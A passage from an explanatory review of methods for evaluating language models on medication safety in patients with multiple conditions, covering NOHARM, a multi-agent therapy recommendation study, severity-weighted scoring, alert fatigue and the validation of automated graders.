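NOHARM is weaker evidence about multimorbidity. Its real consultations will include some patients whose conditions interact, and the physicians could mark one option as ruling out another, but Wu and colleagues report no separate score for these patients. They also made ten variants of each case, for example by adding to the medical history, but specialists kept only changes that didn't affect the right advice. The 1,000 variants therefore resemble the control with harmless conditions rather than cases where conditions interact. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, which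 confirms that irrelevant details alone can cause errors.

### Goals met, conflicts and the number of medicines

A different team designed its measures specifically for patients with several conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Small on four cases written by clinicians. These models are now old. Each worked in three ways:

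- In the direct version, the model simply proposed a treatment plan.
- In the single-agent version, it first listed the patient's goals, matched the medicines to them and looked for conflicts.
- In the team version, it did the same and then called in copies of itself that played specialists. They discussed each conflict for up to five rounds, and a mediator proposed a compromise if they still disagreed.

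The researchers scored each plan against a reference for correctness (precision) and completeness (recall). Acceptable substitutes counted as correct, and correct extra advice did not affect the score. They also counted the drug interactions, contraindications, medicines and goals met in the new plan, and divided each count by the corresponding count for the original plan.

The table shows why completeness isn't enough. It covers a 70-year-old man with chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure and new atrial fibrillation. Each cell lists the direct, single-agent and team results, in that order.

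| | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference actions covered, out of 6 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 4 / 5 |
| Drug interactions (originally 0) | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Contraindications (originally 1) | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| Medicines (originally 5) | 7 / 5 / 5 | 7 / 5 / 5 | 7 / 6 / 5 | 8 / 6 / 6 |

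Qwen2.5 covered five of the six actions every time, but its direct plan added two medicines, introduced an interaction and left the contraindication in place. Most of the improvement came from checking for conflicts step by step, which a single agent could do.

Across the four cases, Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that one agent did as well as a team, and that most errors were omissions. There were exceptions, such as a patient who needed surgery soon after receiving a heart stent, for whom Mistral's team scored 5.5 out of 6 for completeness and its single agent scored 3. Four cases are too few to settle whether teams do better. In NOHARM, teams of newer models sometimes beat the best single model, but the gain depended on a strong model making the final review. Review by a different model also beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points.

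The interaction ratio can't be calculated for the man with atrial fibrillation because he had no drug interactions to begin with and the ratio would divide by zero, so the plain counts are more useful. The researchers also treat fewer medicines as better, but a patient may lack a drug they need. In another of their cases, the number of medicines rose mainly because the models treated the patient's osteoporosis.

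That patient's case also shows how a reference answer can go out of date. She took aspirin after a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, and the aspirin had caused an ulcer. The preferred plan replaced aspirin with clopidogrel and stopped her stomach drug, which can worsen osteoporosis. Current guidelines recommend continuing the stomach drug, so the researchers also accepted plans that kept it.

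In August 2026 the same team published guidelines for such evaluations, *Beyond Accuracy* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They warn that a model with promising technical scores can still have serious safety problems that only a careful reading of its answers reveals. They recommend combining measures like these with expert review of individual cases.

### One answer under three scoring rules

The scoring rule can change how an answer is judged, even when everyone agrees on what the answer contains. Suppose the panel requires six actions for the 78-year-old and grades the harm of omitting each one. The severity grades here are illustrative, but the weights come from NOHARM, where a mild error counts as 1, a moderate error as 8 and a severe error as 24.

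| Required action | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid anti-inflammatory tablets | 24 | No | Yes |
| Keep taking the heart drugs | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Have regular kidney and potassium tests | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Keep exercising | 1 | Yes | No |
| Ask a doctor about another treatment for the pain | 1 | Yes | No |
| Return if the pain gets worse | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Average of parts** | | 83% | 50% |
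| **All parts correct** | | Fail | Fail |
| **Weighted by severity** | | 44% | 93% |

Answer A is thorough but never mentions the tablets. It gets five of six parts right, so it scores well on the average. Answer B is short and much safer, but both answers fail under the all-parts rule. Only the weighted score ranks them correctly, with 19 of the 43 available points for A and 40 for B.

The scores depend on the weights as much as on the rule. If mild, moderate and severe errors counted 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 8 and 24, both answers would score 70%. NOHARM uses 1, 8 and 24 because those weights gave stable rankings of models, but that doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Test designers should fix the weights before seeing any results, then check whether other reasonable weights change the conclusion.

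The weighted score in the table also covers only omissions. NOHARM combines this weighted recall with weighted precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, in an F1 score. Answer A contains no bad advice, so its precision is 100% and its F1 is about 61%. If Answer A also recommended ibuprofen, its precision would fall to 19/43 and its F1 to 44%. A harmless answer that left out a lot could also have an F1 of 44%.

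A single number is therefore not enough. The weighted safety score used to test ATLAS has a similar weakness. A clearer report would give the share of answers with a forbidden action, the share with a severe omission, and a separate score for completeness.

### The cost of too many warnings

A test that penalises omissions but not needless warnings rewards models for warning about everything. In the review that Riyazat and colleagues cite, prescribers overrode 90% of drug interaction alerts. An override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong, because the doctor may have chosen the combination deliberately or dismissed the alert out of habit.

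The Swedish study gives a better idea of how many warnings are useful, although it covers all kinds of prescribing problems, not just interactions. The doctors agreed that 75 of the 1,010 problems (7%) needed action before the patient's next regular visit. A clinician working through the full list would have read about 13 warnings for each one that needed prompt action.

Some warnings were duplicates because the three sets of criteria overlap. The criteria produced 220 warnings about acid-reducing drugs for only 76 patients. The doctors agreed that the problem mattered in five of those patients and needed prompt action in one. Merging duplicates would greatly shorten the list, but most of the remaining warnings would still not matter.

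A model that finds fewer dangers can therefore prevent more harm. In a hypothetical example, one model finds every danger, but clinicians ignore 90% of its warnings, so they act on 10% of the dangers. Another model finds 70% of the dangers and clinicians heed half of its warnings, so they act on 35%. This is why a test should report omissions, the number of warnings per patient, and the share of warnings that clinicians would act on. The arthritis-only version and the control with harmless conditions already reveal false alarms about the tablets.

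### Checking automated graders

Clinicians can't read thousands of free-text answers every time a new model appears, so most large tests use a language model to grade them. How well this works depends on the grading task.

In NOHARM, one model lists the actions in an answer and matches them to options that physicians already rated, and a second model corrects its mistakes. The grader decides only whether the answer covers each action fully, partly or not at all. On 1,410 such decisions, its kappa with physicians averaged 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 between physicians. The result hardly changed when the second model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The checklist grading by Göz and colleagues limits the grader's task in a similar way, and it closely matched a dietitian's grading.

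Models agree much less when they have to judge quality for themselves. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a system that grades harm with a panel of models, cites a study by Nasser in which different models scored the same answers. Each model was consistent with itself, but agreement between models was about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is safer for clinicians to decide in advance which actions are harmful, and for the model to check only whether the answer includes any of them.

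A grader can miss the most serious errors and still have high overall agreement with clinicians, because those errors are rare. If 3% of answers recommend a forbidden drug, a grader that never catches this error can still agree with clinicians 97% of the time. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about six such errors, too few to measure how often the grader misses them. Researchers can instead add forbidden advice to a few hundred good answers and count how often the grader catches it. Clinicians should also check a sample of ordinary answers without seeing the grader's marks, because the NHS study suggests that clinicians who see the marks tend to agree with them.

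In the four-version test, the grader must be equally accurate on all four versions. Suppose a model answers everything correctly, but the grader wrongly fails 5% of answers in each of the three simpler versions and 15% in the version with both conditions, perhaps because those answers are longer. The interaction contrast would then be 15 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 10 percentage points, entirely because of grading errors. Clinicians therefore need to check answers from each version and compare the grader's error rates.
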